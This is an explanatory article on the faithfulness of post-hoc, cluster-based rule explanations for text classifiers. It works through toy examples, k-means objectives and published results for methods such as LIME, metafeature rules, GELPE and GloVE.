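# Do cluster-based rules show what a text classifier actually uses? Testing the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations

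## Text classifiers, their explanations, and what faithfulness means

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, online platforms use them to find abusive posts, and hospitals use them to sort clinical reports. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which hold millions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular email went to the spam folder. Researchers therefore build post-hoc explanations, which account for a trained model's decisions without changing the model. One type groups similar words, or similar internal states of the network, into clusters and states rules about them, such as "if the text falls in the complaint cluster, the label is negative".

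A rule like that can be easy to read and predict the model's labels well even if the model doesn't use the cluster. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model reaches its predictions. It is much harder to check than readability or predictive success.

### From text to label

To process the review "The refund never arrived", software first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers from a table that the network learned in training. At this point "refund" has the same numbers in a complaint as in a thank-you note. A stack of layers then recomputes each token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens, so after a few layers the numbers for "refund" also depend on "never". These lists are called hidden states. The basic version of BERT, the 2018 Google model from which many text classifiers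 descend, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

BERT-style classifiers also place a special marker token at the start of the text. It stands for no word, and its hidden state in the last layer, call it h, serves as a summary of the whole text. A final linear layer turns h into one score per label:

s = W·h + b

Here W and b are numbers learned in training. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. If "negative" scores 2 and "positive" scores 0, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the label is "negative".

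Small networks of this type are still widely used, although large language models can do the same job from a written instruction. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three BERT-family classifiers with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The small models matched or beat the large ones at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Both large models now have successors, so the accuracy comparison is dated, but speed is still a reason to use small models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised models, against half a second to five seconds for a language model that writes out its answer.

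Real systems differ from the textbook scheme in ways that matter for explaining them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses LegalBERT, a BERT variant trained on legal text, to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. A case can involve several, so the model makes ten separate yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. The network takes at most 512 tokens, and about four in five of the documents are longer than that, so the researchers kept the first 256 tokens and the last 256 and dropped the middle. A lawyer might find an explanation excellent when it points to a paragraph from the middle of a long judgment, even though the network never received that paragraph.

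### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that a small decision tree is its own global explanation, because a reader can take in the whole tree. A reader can't do this with a twelve-layer network, so someone has to construct the explanation separately.

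*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local method. LIME makes many copies of a text with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of word-presence features to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The words with the largest weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the influential words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labelled "Atheism".

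This is a strong example of a useful explanation, because it exposed a bad classifier whose accuracy had made it look good. But Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature can matter near one text and not across the whole dataset, or the other way round. They also distinguish the features in the explanation from the features in the model. LIME describes a prediction by which words are present or absent, even if the classifier uses quite different features.

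Most explanation methods for BERT-type models are local. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight methods, all post-hoc, of which five are purely local, two are purely global and one is counted as both. Cluster-based rules mostly attempt global explanation, since one rule covers every text in its cluster. This breadth is attractive to anyone who has to judge a whole system, but it also means that one short sentence describes thousands of separate computations, which may not have much in common.

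### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized researchers for confusing it with faithfulness and argued for evaluating the two separately. They give the example of a second network trained on human-written explanations to justify each of the classifier's decisions. Its justifications will probably sound sensible, but nothing guarantees that they match what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who receives it with a prediction about reoffending.

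We therefore can't test faithfulness by asking people. If they already understood how the model reached its prediction, they would not need an explanation. Comparing the explanation with words that experts have marked as relevant doesn't work either, because a model can reach the right label for a bad reason, and a faithful explanation would have to show that reason. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) uses passages that specialists had selected as grounds for a cancer diagnosis. It assumes that the passages are plausible and tests separately whether they are faithful to the classifier.

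Explanations can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this kind of helpfulness utility and treats it as a third property, separate from the other two.

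Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. Under a strict standard, a critic needs to find only one such input to reject a method, and researchers were rejecting one method after another this way. A standard that every method fails doesn't help anyone choose between explanations, so Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or for some neighbourhoods of similar texts but not others.

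They left others to work out how to measure faithfulness, and researchers still haven't agreed on a measure. The graded view has lasted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts it and adds the sound condition that a check must be able to refute an explanation as well as support it. But Sun still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the model.

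### Three claims behind one rule

Part of the difficulty is that "the model's reasoning process" is vague. Someone who offers the rule "complaint cluster means negative" could mean any of three things.

They might mean only that the rule predicts the model's labels. To test this, one applies the rule and the model to the same new texts and measures the share of texts on which their labels match, which is called the rule's fidelity.

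They might mean that the model responds to the words the rule names. Counting matches can't show this, because a word may just tend to appear alongside whatever the model actually responds to. Testing it requires deleting or replacing those words and running the model again.

Or they might mean that the model's computation passes through the components the rule names. A component is any internal part that one can change separately, such as a neuron or a cluster of hidden states. The test is to change the component while keeping the text the same, and see whether the prediction changes. Changing words would be too imprecise, because it alters hidden states throughout the network, including ones with no effect on the label.

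Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. A model's output may depend on "not" even though the rule "not means negative" predicts its labels badly, because of phrases like "not bad". Its output may also depend on "refund" even though the cluster an analyst named "refund" contributes nothing, because the word affects the output through other parts of the network.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

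Suppose a classifier uses two facts about a review. C is 1 if the review contains a complaint and 0 otherwise, and L is 1 if the review is long and 0 if it is short. The model computes

score = 1 − 3C + 0·L

and gives the label "positive" if the score is above 0. Now take 100 reviews in which, as often happens, unhappy customers write more:

| | Long | Short | Model's score and label |
|---|---|---|---|
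| Complaint | 45 | 5 | −2, negative |
| No complaint | 5 | 45 | 1, positive |

An analyst who cannot see the formula sorts the reviews by length and proposes the rule "long means negative, short means positive". The rule matches the model's label on 90 of the 100 reviews: the 45 long complaints and the 45 short reviews without a complaint.

Setting L to 0 in every review makes the 50 long reviews count as short but changes no predictions, because the model multiplies L by zero. Setting C to 0 instead raises the scores of the 50 complaints from −2 to 1, which changes all 50 predictions. The rule predicts the model's labels well but misidentifies what produces them.

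The figure of 90 depends as much on the reviews as on the model. With 25 reviews in each of the four cells, the same rule would match the same model on 50 out of 100, no better than chance. The rule is also not 90% faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's graded sense, because length has no more effect on the 90 reviews where rule and model agree than on the other ten. Length is still one of the model's two inputs, so a search for information about length inside the model would succeed.

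The example is simpler than a real network because C and L are both the features of the text and the only components of the model. Changing one number therefore tests the claim about words and the claim about components together. A real review has no single value that can be changed to add or remove a complaint, and a real hidden state has hundreds of numbers, so the two claims need separate experiments.

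### The same mistake outside the toy

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that an explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still rest on the wrong feature. Their proof uses two features that always have equal values, where the model depends on one and the explanation is based on the other. Fidelity would prove faithfulness if two models that make the same predictions had to reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg later listed this as one of the assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing it.

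They also showed that misleading rules can lead people to trust a model. Using records of defendants released on bail in the United States, they built a model that relied on race and gender, then a set of rules that mentioned neither and still matched the model on 98.2% of held-out cases. Of the law students shown these rules, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those shown the model itself. The groups had only about ten people each, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is large. Another set of rules, which did mention race and gender, had nearly the same fidelity, matching the model on 98.9% of cases, but only 10% of the students shown those rules said they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

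A rule with high fidelity can hide a model's use of race, but it can also wrongly suggest that a model uses race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the fitted model could use race even if COMPAS did not. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

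An auditor's next step depends on whether the explanation is faithful. A shop that believed the length rule might ask its customers for shorter reviews, but no labels would change. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found in experiments on hate speech that explanations based on the input text could flag individual biased predictions but could not reliably identify the fairest of several models. El Kacemi and colleagues retrained the legal classifier with a penalty intended to weaken stereotypes. The disparities between demographic groups did not shrink, but in all five training runs the explanations got worse at picking out words that reproduce the prediction on their own. Anyone who used the explanations to measure fairness would have wrongly concluded that it had changed.

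Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the outcome to be predicted. A set of rules written entirely in clinical terms might match the predictions of a model trained on such data quite closely without mentioning the ID number. An auditor reading those rules would have every reason to approve the model, which could then fail at another hospital where ID numbers follow a different pattern.

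## How clusters are built and turned into rules

An analyst can cluster the words of the input, the hidden states that the network computes from them, or explanations that another method has produced for individual predictions. All three can lead to rules that look the same, such as "if the text falls in the complaint cluster, the label is negative." The classifier computes none of these clusters, but they depend on its computation to different degrees.

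### Words, hidden states and explanations

Word clusters usually come from the texts alone. A program groups words that tend to occur in the same reviews, such as "refund", "broken" and "rude". The classifier takes those words as input, but it has no step that looks up their group. It may happen to treat all three words alike, but the clusters can't show whether it does, because they are based only on the reviews.

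To cluster hidden states, the analyst runs many texts through the trained network, saves the list of numbers that one layer produces for each input, and groups the lists that are close together. The network computes the hidden states but not the clusters. It passes the 768 numbers in each hidden state to the next layer without comparing them with the centre of any cluster. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) clusters the hidden states of trained text models first, then matches the clusters to the task's labels. One cluster, from a BERT model that detects hate speech, consists of racial slurs. That cluster is probably related to the model's labels, but the clustering step doesn't establish a connection.

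The choice of layer also affects the clusters. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) found that clusters in the lower layers of seven language models mostly reflect the form of words, such as shared prefixes and endings, while clusters in the middle and higher layers better reflect grammatical relations. Two analysts who cluster different layers of the same network could therefore write rules about quite different things.

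Explanation clusters are the furthest from the network. The analyst starts with a local explanation for each of many texts, such as "harmful because it asks for a weapon", and groups the similar ones. The network computes neither these explanations nor the groups. It contributes only its labels and whatever evidence the local method collected by running it. Analysts of tabular data also merge local explanations, typically by generating many candidate rules and keeping a subset.

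A network can compute hidden states without reasoning with clusters of them. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, sorted the activity of four layers of an image classifier into 15 clusters each, predicted the label from the clusters an image fell into, and treated the route from image to cluster to label as a model of the network's reasoning. Their surrogate matched the network on 92.3% of test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but on only 61% from the harder CIFAR-100. Cluster membership therefore preserved most of the information about the label on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the surrogate lost much of what determined the network's labels, either in the clustering or in the simple step from clusters to labels.

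### What k-means minimises

K-means is the best-known clustering algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The aim is to make the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σⱼ Σ_{i in cluster j} ‖hᵢ − μⱼ‖²

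Here hᵢ is the hidden state of text i, μⱼ is the mean of the hidden states in cluster j, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two. J, the within-cluster sum of squares, includes neither the model's label nor the last layer's parameters, W and b. Setting every entry of W to zero would make the classifier give all texts the same label, but k-means would still return the same clusters.

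In the earlier example of 100 toy reviews, the model's score is 1 − 3C and length has no effect. If the network stores each review as the hidden state (C, 10L), a long complaint is (1, 10) and a short review without a complaint is (0, 0). The last layer would then multiply the second number by zero.

Splitting the reviews by length gives two clusters of 50. In the long cluster, the second number is always 10, while C is 1 for 45 reviews and 0 for five. The mean of C is therefore 0.9, so the squared distances add up to 45 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9² = 4.5. The short cluster is the mirror image and adds another 4.5, so J = 9.

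Splitting by complaint makes C constant within each cluster, but the second number varies. In the complaint cluster, it is 10 for 45 reviews and 0 for five. The mean is 9, so the squared deviations sum to 45 × 1² + 5 × 9² = 450. The other cluster also adds 450, so J = 900.

K-means with k = 2 therefore splits the texts by length. The two clusters are far apart, the network stores length, and the resulting rule, "long cluster means negative", has a fidelity of 90%, even though the model doesn't use length.

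Standardising the features removes length's advantage but doesn't give complaint one. It divides each feature by its standard deviation, so that none counts for more just because of its scale. In the toy example, both splits then have J = 36, and k-means has no way to break the tie in favour of the feature the model uses. Changing the algorithm may not help either. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) builds its clusters by merging smaller ones step by step, but its criterion is also the variance within clusters.

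The grouping can also include the classifier's label. *ProToMEx* (2026) turns each input and its predicted label into a document, then fits a topic model, an algorithm that groups words which tend to occur together. The label is one of the words, so the explanation of a label consists of the topics in which that word is prominent. A similar approach works in the toy example if we add a third number to each hidden state, 10 if the model's label is negative and 0 if it is positive. The split by length then scores 909 and the split by complaint scores 900. Lower is better, so the clustering now chooses the split by complaint, but with a number slightly smaller than 10 it would still choose the split by length.

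Clusters made this way follow whatever predicts the labels best. This helps in the toy example, where complaint predicts the labels better than length does. It would not have helped with the two features in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, which predict the labels equally well because their values are always equal.

### Which features dominate the distances in real networks

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found something like the toy example's factor of ten in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 numbers in each hidden state. They compared hidden states by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and found that between one and five of the 768 positions dominated the result in the later layers. In BERT's eleventh layer, the similarities they computed after removing a single position accounted for less than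 5% of the variation in the original ones. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, the distance in the k-means objective.

They then set one dimension of the hidden states at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. The dimensions that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions in the same way, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's last layer. Many of these dimensions tracked punctuation or a word's position in the text. An analyst who clustered the unstandardised hidden states could easily have found groups based on word position and labelled them as something more meaningful. Standardising largely solved this problem.

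The problem also seems milder in newer models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest position holds about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five together about 19%. Variance and cosine similarity are different measures, so these numbers can't be compared directly with the 2021 ones, but 9% of the variance isn't enough for one position to determine a clustering by itself.

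A position with high variance can also be informative. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) tested whether a threshold on the single highest-variance position could replace a classifier. On a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them, this lowered performance by at most 3.4% in GPT-2, ALBERT and two other models, but by between 23% and 34% in BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. An analyst therefore can't tell from a position's variance alone whether it carries the information needed for the task.

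In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a subtler bias that standardising can't correct. They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input. One answer depended on a simple weighted sum of the inputs, the other on a complicated combination of them. The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both off in the same way. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in the hidden states just before that layer, and the hard one for around 5%. In a plot of the main directions of variation, the points clustered clearly by the easy answer, with no visible trace of the hard one.

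Rescaling individual positions wouldn't do much here, because most of them respond to the easy answer, and even those that carry the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one. In the toy example, k-means finds a feature that the model ignores, whereas in this network it would miss a feature that the model uses. The analyst would write correct rules about half of what the network does and not suspect that anything was missing. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network that includes BERT, and also biases in favour of features that are merely common in the training data.

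### Rules from groups of words

Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2021) developed an early form of cluster-based rules in *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*. They wanted to increase coverage, the share of inputs to which a rule applies. If "refund" occurs in one review out of a hundred, a rule about "refund" leaves the other 99 unexplained, and imitating a classifier may take hundreds of such rules. A rule about a group of words applies to many more texts.

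Ramon and colleagues begin with a large table that has one row per text and one column per word, and approximate it by the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. One describes each text in terms of k word groups, and the other gives the weight of every word in every group. Each word then goes only to the group in which it has the largest weight. For each text, the program adds up the values of the words in a group and divides by the number of words in the text. The researchers call the result a metafeature. If the values are plain word counts, a 20-word text with four words from a group of complaint words would score 0.2 on that group's metafeature.

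Next they run the classifier on all the texts and replace the dataset's labels with the classifier's own. They then fit a decision tree that predicts these labels from the metafeatures. At each branch the tree-building algorithm, CART, picks the metafeature and threshold that best separate the labels. Ramon and colleagues allow at most five branches in a row, so the tree gives at most 32 rules with up to five conditions each. The classifier's labels shape the tree, but they affect the groups only through k, the number of groups, which Ramon and colleagues choose to give the highest fidelity on texts held back for this purpose.

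The model explained in the main experiments was a logistic regression, which gives each word its own weight and adds up the weights of the words in the text. We therefore know without any experiment that it doesn't compute the metafeatures. Two words in the same group can even have opposite weights.

They tested the method on nine datasets. Seven record behaviour, such as the films someone watched or the Facebook pages they liked. Only two consist of text. Airline contains tweets about US airlines, and 20news contains newsgroup posts that the model sorts into "atheism" and everything else. The table compares trees built from single features (words, films, pages) with trees built from groups of features. All figures except k are percentages.

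| Dataset | k | Fidelity, single | Fidelity, groups | Stability, single | Stability, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens100 | 100 | 72.4 | 75.3 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Movielens1m | 10 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 8.5 | 75.2 |
| Airline (text) | 700 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 33.1 | 17.7 |
| Facebook | 70 | 75.1 | 81.7 | 11.7 | 18.8 |
| Yahoomovies | 100 | 77.3 | 80.4 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| Tafeng | 10 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 20.4 | 76.6 |
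| 20news (text) | 70 | 96.4 | 96.1 | 26.5 | 15.8 |
| Libimseti | 10 | 77.2 | 94.5 | 24.3 | 65.4 |
| Flickr | 30 | 63.2 | 83.7 | 38.4 | 38.7 |

Groups gave higher fidelity than single features on eight of the nine datasets, by 6.05 percentage points on average over all nine. About 70% of that gain comes from Flickr and Libimseti. On Flickr, single features were so rare that the tree gave almost every picture the more common label, which left a lot of room for improvement. Libimseti, a set of ratings from a Czech dating site, calls for more caution because three of its reported figures can't all be correct. For another way of forming the groups, the rules reportedly match the dataset's labels 99.63% of the time and the model's labels 93.12% of the time, but the model is right only 82.71% of the time. With two labels, rules that are almost always right can agree with such a model at most about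 83% of the time.

The groups made hardly any difference on the two text datasets, with a gain of 0.26 points on Airline and a loss of 0.27 on 20news. The high fidelity on 20news also means little, because only about 4% of the posts concern atheism, so a rule that never gave that label would match the model on nearly 96% of them.

Stability is how consistently the method gives the same explanation when the training data change slightly. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random resamples of the training data, built a tree from each, and compared the features in every pair of trees by their Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of features that the two trees share divided by the number that occur in either. If one tree uses "refund", "late" and "rude" and another uses "refund", "late" and "broken", they share two of four features, so the coefficient is 0.5. Groups are rarely identical in two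 resamples, so Ramon and colleagues counted two groups as the same if their top 20 words had a coefficient above 0.5, which requires at least 14 shared words.

By this measure, groups and single features were about equally stable overall, but groups were less stable on both text datasets. The number of groups explains part of this. With k = 10, the same few groups appear in tree after tree, while with k = 700, the resamples produce different groups and the trees choose different ones. Fidelity usually rises with k up to a point and then falls. An analyst who tunes k for fidelity alone, as Ramon and colleagues did, may therefore get rules that would have been different if a few texts had been missing.

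They also required metafeatures to be "faithful" to the original features, meaning that they should preserve the information needed to tell the predicted labels apart. They used the fidelity of the finished rules as a proxy for this. In the toy example, length would do quite well on this requirement, although the model ignores it.

The researchers assumed, without testing it, that people understand the automatic groups. For Facebook and Movielens1m, they also had categories drawn up by experts, which are readable by design. Rules based on these categories had lower fidelity than rules based on the automatic groups. On Movielens1m, they also had lower fidelity than rules based on single films (71.5% compared with 75.5%).

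### Rules from merged explanations

*From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) starts from local explanations instead. Its method, GELPE, runs a local explainer such as LIME over many texts, averages the score of each word (in its dictionary form), and keeps the K highest-scoring words for each label. It then records which of these words, or close pairs of them, appear in each text, and fits a CART tree to a BERT classifier's labels. The rules apply in order, each only if no earlier rule did. The rules for spam in YouTube comments include words like "subscribe" and the misspelling "suscribe". GELPE doesn't form clusters of meaning, but a later method that does was compared with it.

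That method is GloVE, which Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) describe in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*. It explains language models that judge other text. The two judges in the experiments, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, decide whether a prompt is harmful.

GloVE needs a local explanation for each prompt, which a companion algorithm called CLoVE supplies. For example, the judge wrongly labelled the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A separate language model writes reasons for each label and condenses them into short phrases, or concepts. LIME finds the words that push the judge towards each label, which here are "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another language model then drops the concepts that those words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the question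 is harmful because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

LIME is the only part of this method that tests the judge. The concepts come from a different model, which generates justifications for the label, and the check determines whether a phrase fits a list of words. Gajcin and colleagues write that the verified concepts are causally sufficient to flip the judge's decision, but no step in their algorithm removes a concept from the text and runs the judge again.

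GloVE collects the concepts from all prompts in a network of arrows, where each arrow leads from a "because" concept to a "despite" concept in the same explanation. It then shrinks this network over many rounds:

1. **Clustering** picks a set of similar concepts that support the same label. Similarity here means closeness in meaning between phrases, and the judge plays no part in it.
2. **Summarising** has a language model propose several names for the set.
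3. **Verification** uses FactReasoner, a program that estimates how probable it is that one statement follows from another. GloVE keeps the name that follows from the largest number of concepts, and merges only the concepts from which it follows with a probability above a threshold. The others stay as they were.

The merged concept has all the arrows of its members. At the end, each remaining concept u gives a rule of the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v", where v lists all the concepts that u's arrows point to. The rule applies to a text that contains u and at least one concept in v. If u has no arrows, the rule is "harmful IF u".

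Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every pairing of "because" and "despite" from the local explanations in the global rules. But merging can also create pairings that never occurred. For example, one local explanation might be "weapon request despite video game" and another "poison request despite cooking". If GloVE merges the two requests into "dangerous request", the new rule also covers a request for poison in a video game, and nobody has checked how the judge labels those. The proof also covers only how the global rules relate to the local explanations, so the rules can still be wrong about the judge if the local explanations were.

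Gajcin and colleagues measured fidelity on seven datasets, again in percent:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
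| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE is far ahead on most datasets. For LlamaGuard, GELPE's plain word rules do as well or better on six of the seven, and GloVE's 57% and 60% on OpenAIMod and XSTest are poor for a choice between two labels. GELPE probably leads on those two sets because it gives nearly everything the more common label. Its F-scores there, which are higher when rules find both labels, are only 0.28 and 0.08, compared with 0.67 and 0.66 for GloVE.

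The researchers also tested rewritten prompts. When they pasted unrelated text around the prompts in OpenAIMod, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. They credit GloVE with robustness, but this is a bad sign for an explanation. Granite Guardian had started to make different decisions, so rules that described its decisions should have become less accurate too.

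In a small study, 18 of the researchers' colleagues read the rules for XSTest and predicted the judge's label for ten prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants did find GloVE's rules more useful. The concepts seem to make the rules more plausible without helping people predict the judge's labels.

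### Errors from each stage, and what happens when one is removed

Every stage between the classifier and the finished rule can add errors. Grouping can combine words that the classifier treats differently. A local explainer can pick the wrong words, and a language model asked for reasons can give good ones that the judge didn't use. A name can be too broad for its cluster, and a small tree leaves out exceptions. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which fits a shallow tree to the labels of a classifier for networks of linked items, traces all disagreement between rules and model to the features used to build the rules and the limit on the tree's size. GloVE has more possible sources of error, and a fidelity of 60% doesn't show which of them caused the disagreement.

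A simple check is to remove or replace one stage and rebuild the rules with the same classifier and texts. Any change in the rules must then come from how the analyst produced them.

Agiollo and colleagues ran GELPE with seven different local explainers, which mostly disagreed about which words mattered, even for simple spam filters. With 50 words per label on the YouTube comments, fidelity was 88.0% with LIME but 43.2%, worse than tossing a coin, with SHAP, a popular alternative that scores words by the effect of deleting them. On tweets about the 2016 American presidential election, one explainer led to 639 rules with about 20 conditions each and a fidelity of 59%, while another led to 16 rules with about four conditions each and a fidelity of 68%. An auditor who saw only one of these rule sets could not tell how much of it came from the choice of explainer.

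Gajcin and colleagues removed GloVE's verification stage, FactReasoner. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests, so on the latter the rules gave the opposite label every time. Fidelity rose from 93% to 100% on HarmBench, although they report a decrease on all datasets for this judge. For LlamaGuard, fidelity fell from 77% to 32% on SafeRLHF but rose from 57% to 69% on XSTest. It also rose from 56% to 73% on OpenAIMod, but the F-score there dropped to zero, so the rules had apparently stopped finding any harmful prompts.

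The smaller differences may be noise, since the complete method's scores in this experiment differ from those in the main comparison by up to nine points for the same judges and datasets. The large drops show that verification matters a great deal for matching the judge's labels on some datasets. They don't show that verification brings the rules closer to how the judge reaches those labels, because FactReasoner compares phrases with each other without querying the judge.

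The comparison between groups and single features by Ramon and colleagues can serve as the same kind of check, since a tree built from single words skips the clustering. On the airline tweets, this lowers fidelity from 90.8% to 90.5%. Rules based on individual words match the classifier almost as often as rules based on groups, so an auditor can't take the 90.8% as evidence that the classifier uses the groups.

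## Agreement between the rules and the model's predictions

The comparison between words and groups, like most of the results so far, uses fidelity. Fidelity is easy to measure, but a particular value is harder to interpret.

### Fidelity, coverage and rule precision

Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to text x, and g(x) the label that the rules give. On n test texts,

fidelity = (number of texts with g(x) = f(x)) / n

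A single rule R usually applies to only some of the texts. Two more numbers describe it:

coverage(R) = (number of texts to which R applies) / n

precision(R) = (number of those texts to which the classifier gives R's label) / (number of texts to which R applies)

In a decision tree, exactly one rule applies to each text, so fidelity is the sum of each rule's coverage times its precision. The toy rule about length consists of two such rules, each with coverage 0.5 and precision 0.9, so its fidelity is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

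Other rule sets leave some texts uncovered, and fidelity then depends on how the analyst treats them. Suppose the rules cover 60 of 100 texts and match the classifier on 57 of those. Fidelity is 95% if the analyst counts only the covered texts and 57% if the analyst counts uncovered texts as failures. If the analyst gives the other 40 texts a default label that matches the classifier half the time, fidelity is 77%.

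A rule can easily achieve high precision by covering few texts. For example, a rule that quotes a whole review is perfectly precise but applies only to that review. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, calls a classifier explainable if nearly every input lies in a region that a rule can describe and where the label never changes. Mullins conjectures that all classifiers in practical use meet this condition. If so, there is a perfectly precise rule for almost any input, but that rule may cover very few other inputs. Mullins leaves open how to guarantee a minimum coverage.

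*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off between correctness and coverage on film reviews. It used Anchors, a method that takes one text and looks for a short rule under which the label rarely changes. When the vocabulary grew from 10 words to 10,000, the rules' average correctness rose from 54% to 65%, while their average coverage fell from 32% to 7%.

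### Consistency and sufficiency

Anchors attaches a separate explanation to each text, so there is no single rule set whose fidelity one could measure. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* proposes two measures for such cases. Each gives the probability that another text x′ receives the same label as x, but they draw x′ from different groups:

- **Consistency** draws x′ from the texts that received the same explanation as x.
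- **Sufficiency** draws x′ from all the texts to which the explanation of x applies, including those that received a different one. (Experiments that delete words use the same name for another measure.)

Suppose 100 reviews contain the word "refund". For 20 of them, the method gives the explanation "contains 'refund'", and the classifier labels all 20 negative. The other 80 receive explanations about other words, and the classifier labels 40 of them negative. The explanation has a consistency of 100% on the 20 reviews, but its sufficiency is only 60%, because the classifier labels 60 of the 100 reviews with "refund" negative. A reader who assumed that the classifier labels every review with "refund" negative would be wrong about 40 of the 100.

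The sufficiency of an Anchors explanation equals its rule precision. In a decision tree, sufficiency also equals consistency, because every text that a rule applies to receives that rule as its explanation. However, the average sufficiency over all texts differs from fidelity. If a rule in the tree has a precision of 0.9, two texts drawn from its group share a label with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The toy rule about length therefore has a fidelity of 90% but a consistency of 82%.

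An explanation method can be perfectly consistent and still be useless. For example, a method that wrote "A" for every positive text and "B" for every negative one would be perfectly consistent. SHAP is also always perfectly consistent, because its word scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two texts with the same scores must have the same label. If every text gets a different explanation, nobody can estimate consistency from a sample, because no two texts share an explanation.

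Consistency and sufficiency also depend on which inputs occur. In the framework's example, an explanation of an animal recogniser ignores marsupials, which might be fine in North America but not in Australia. The framework presents both as measures of faithfulness, but they compare only labels, so they can't distinguish a rule that the model follows from one that happens to match its predictions.

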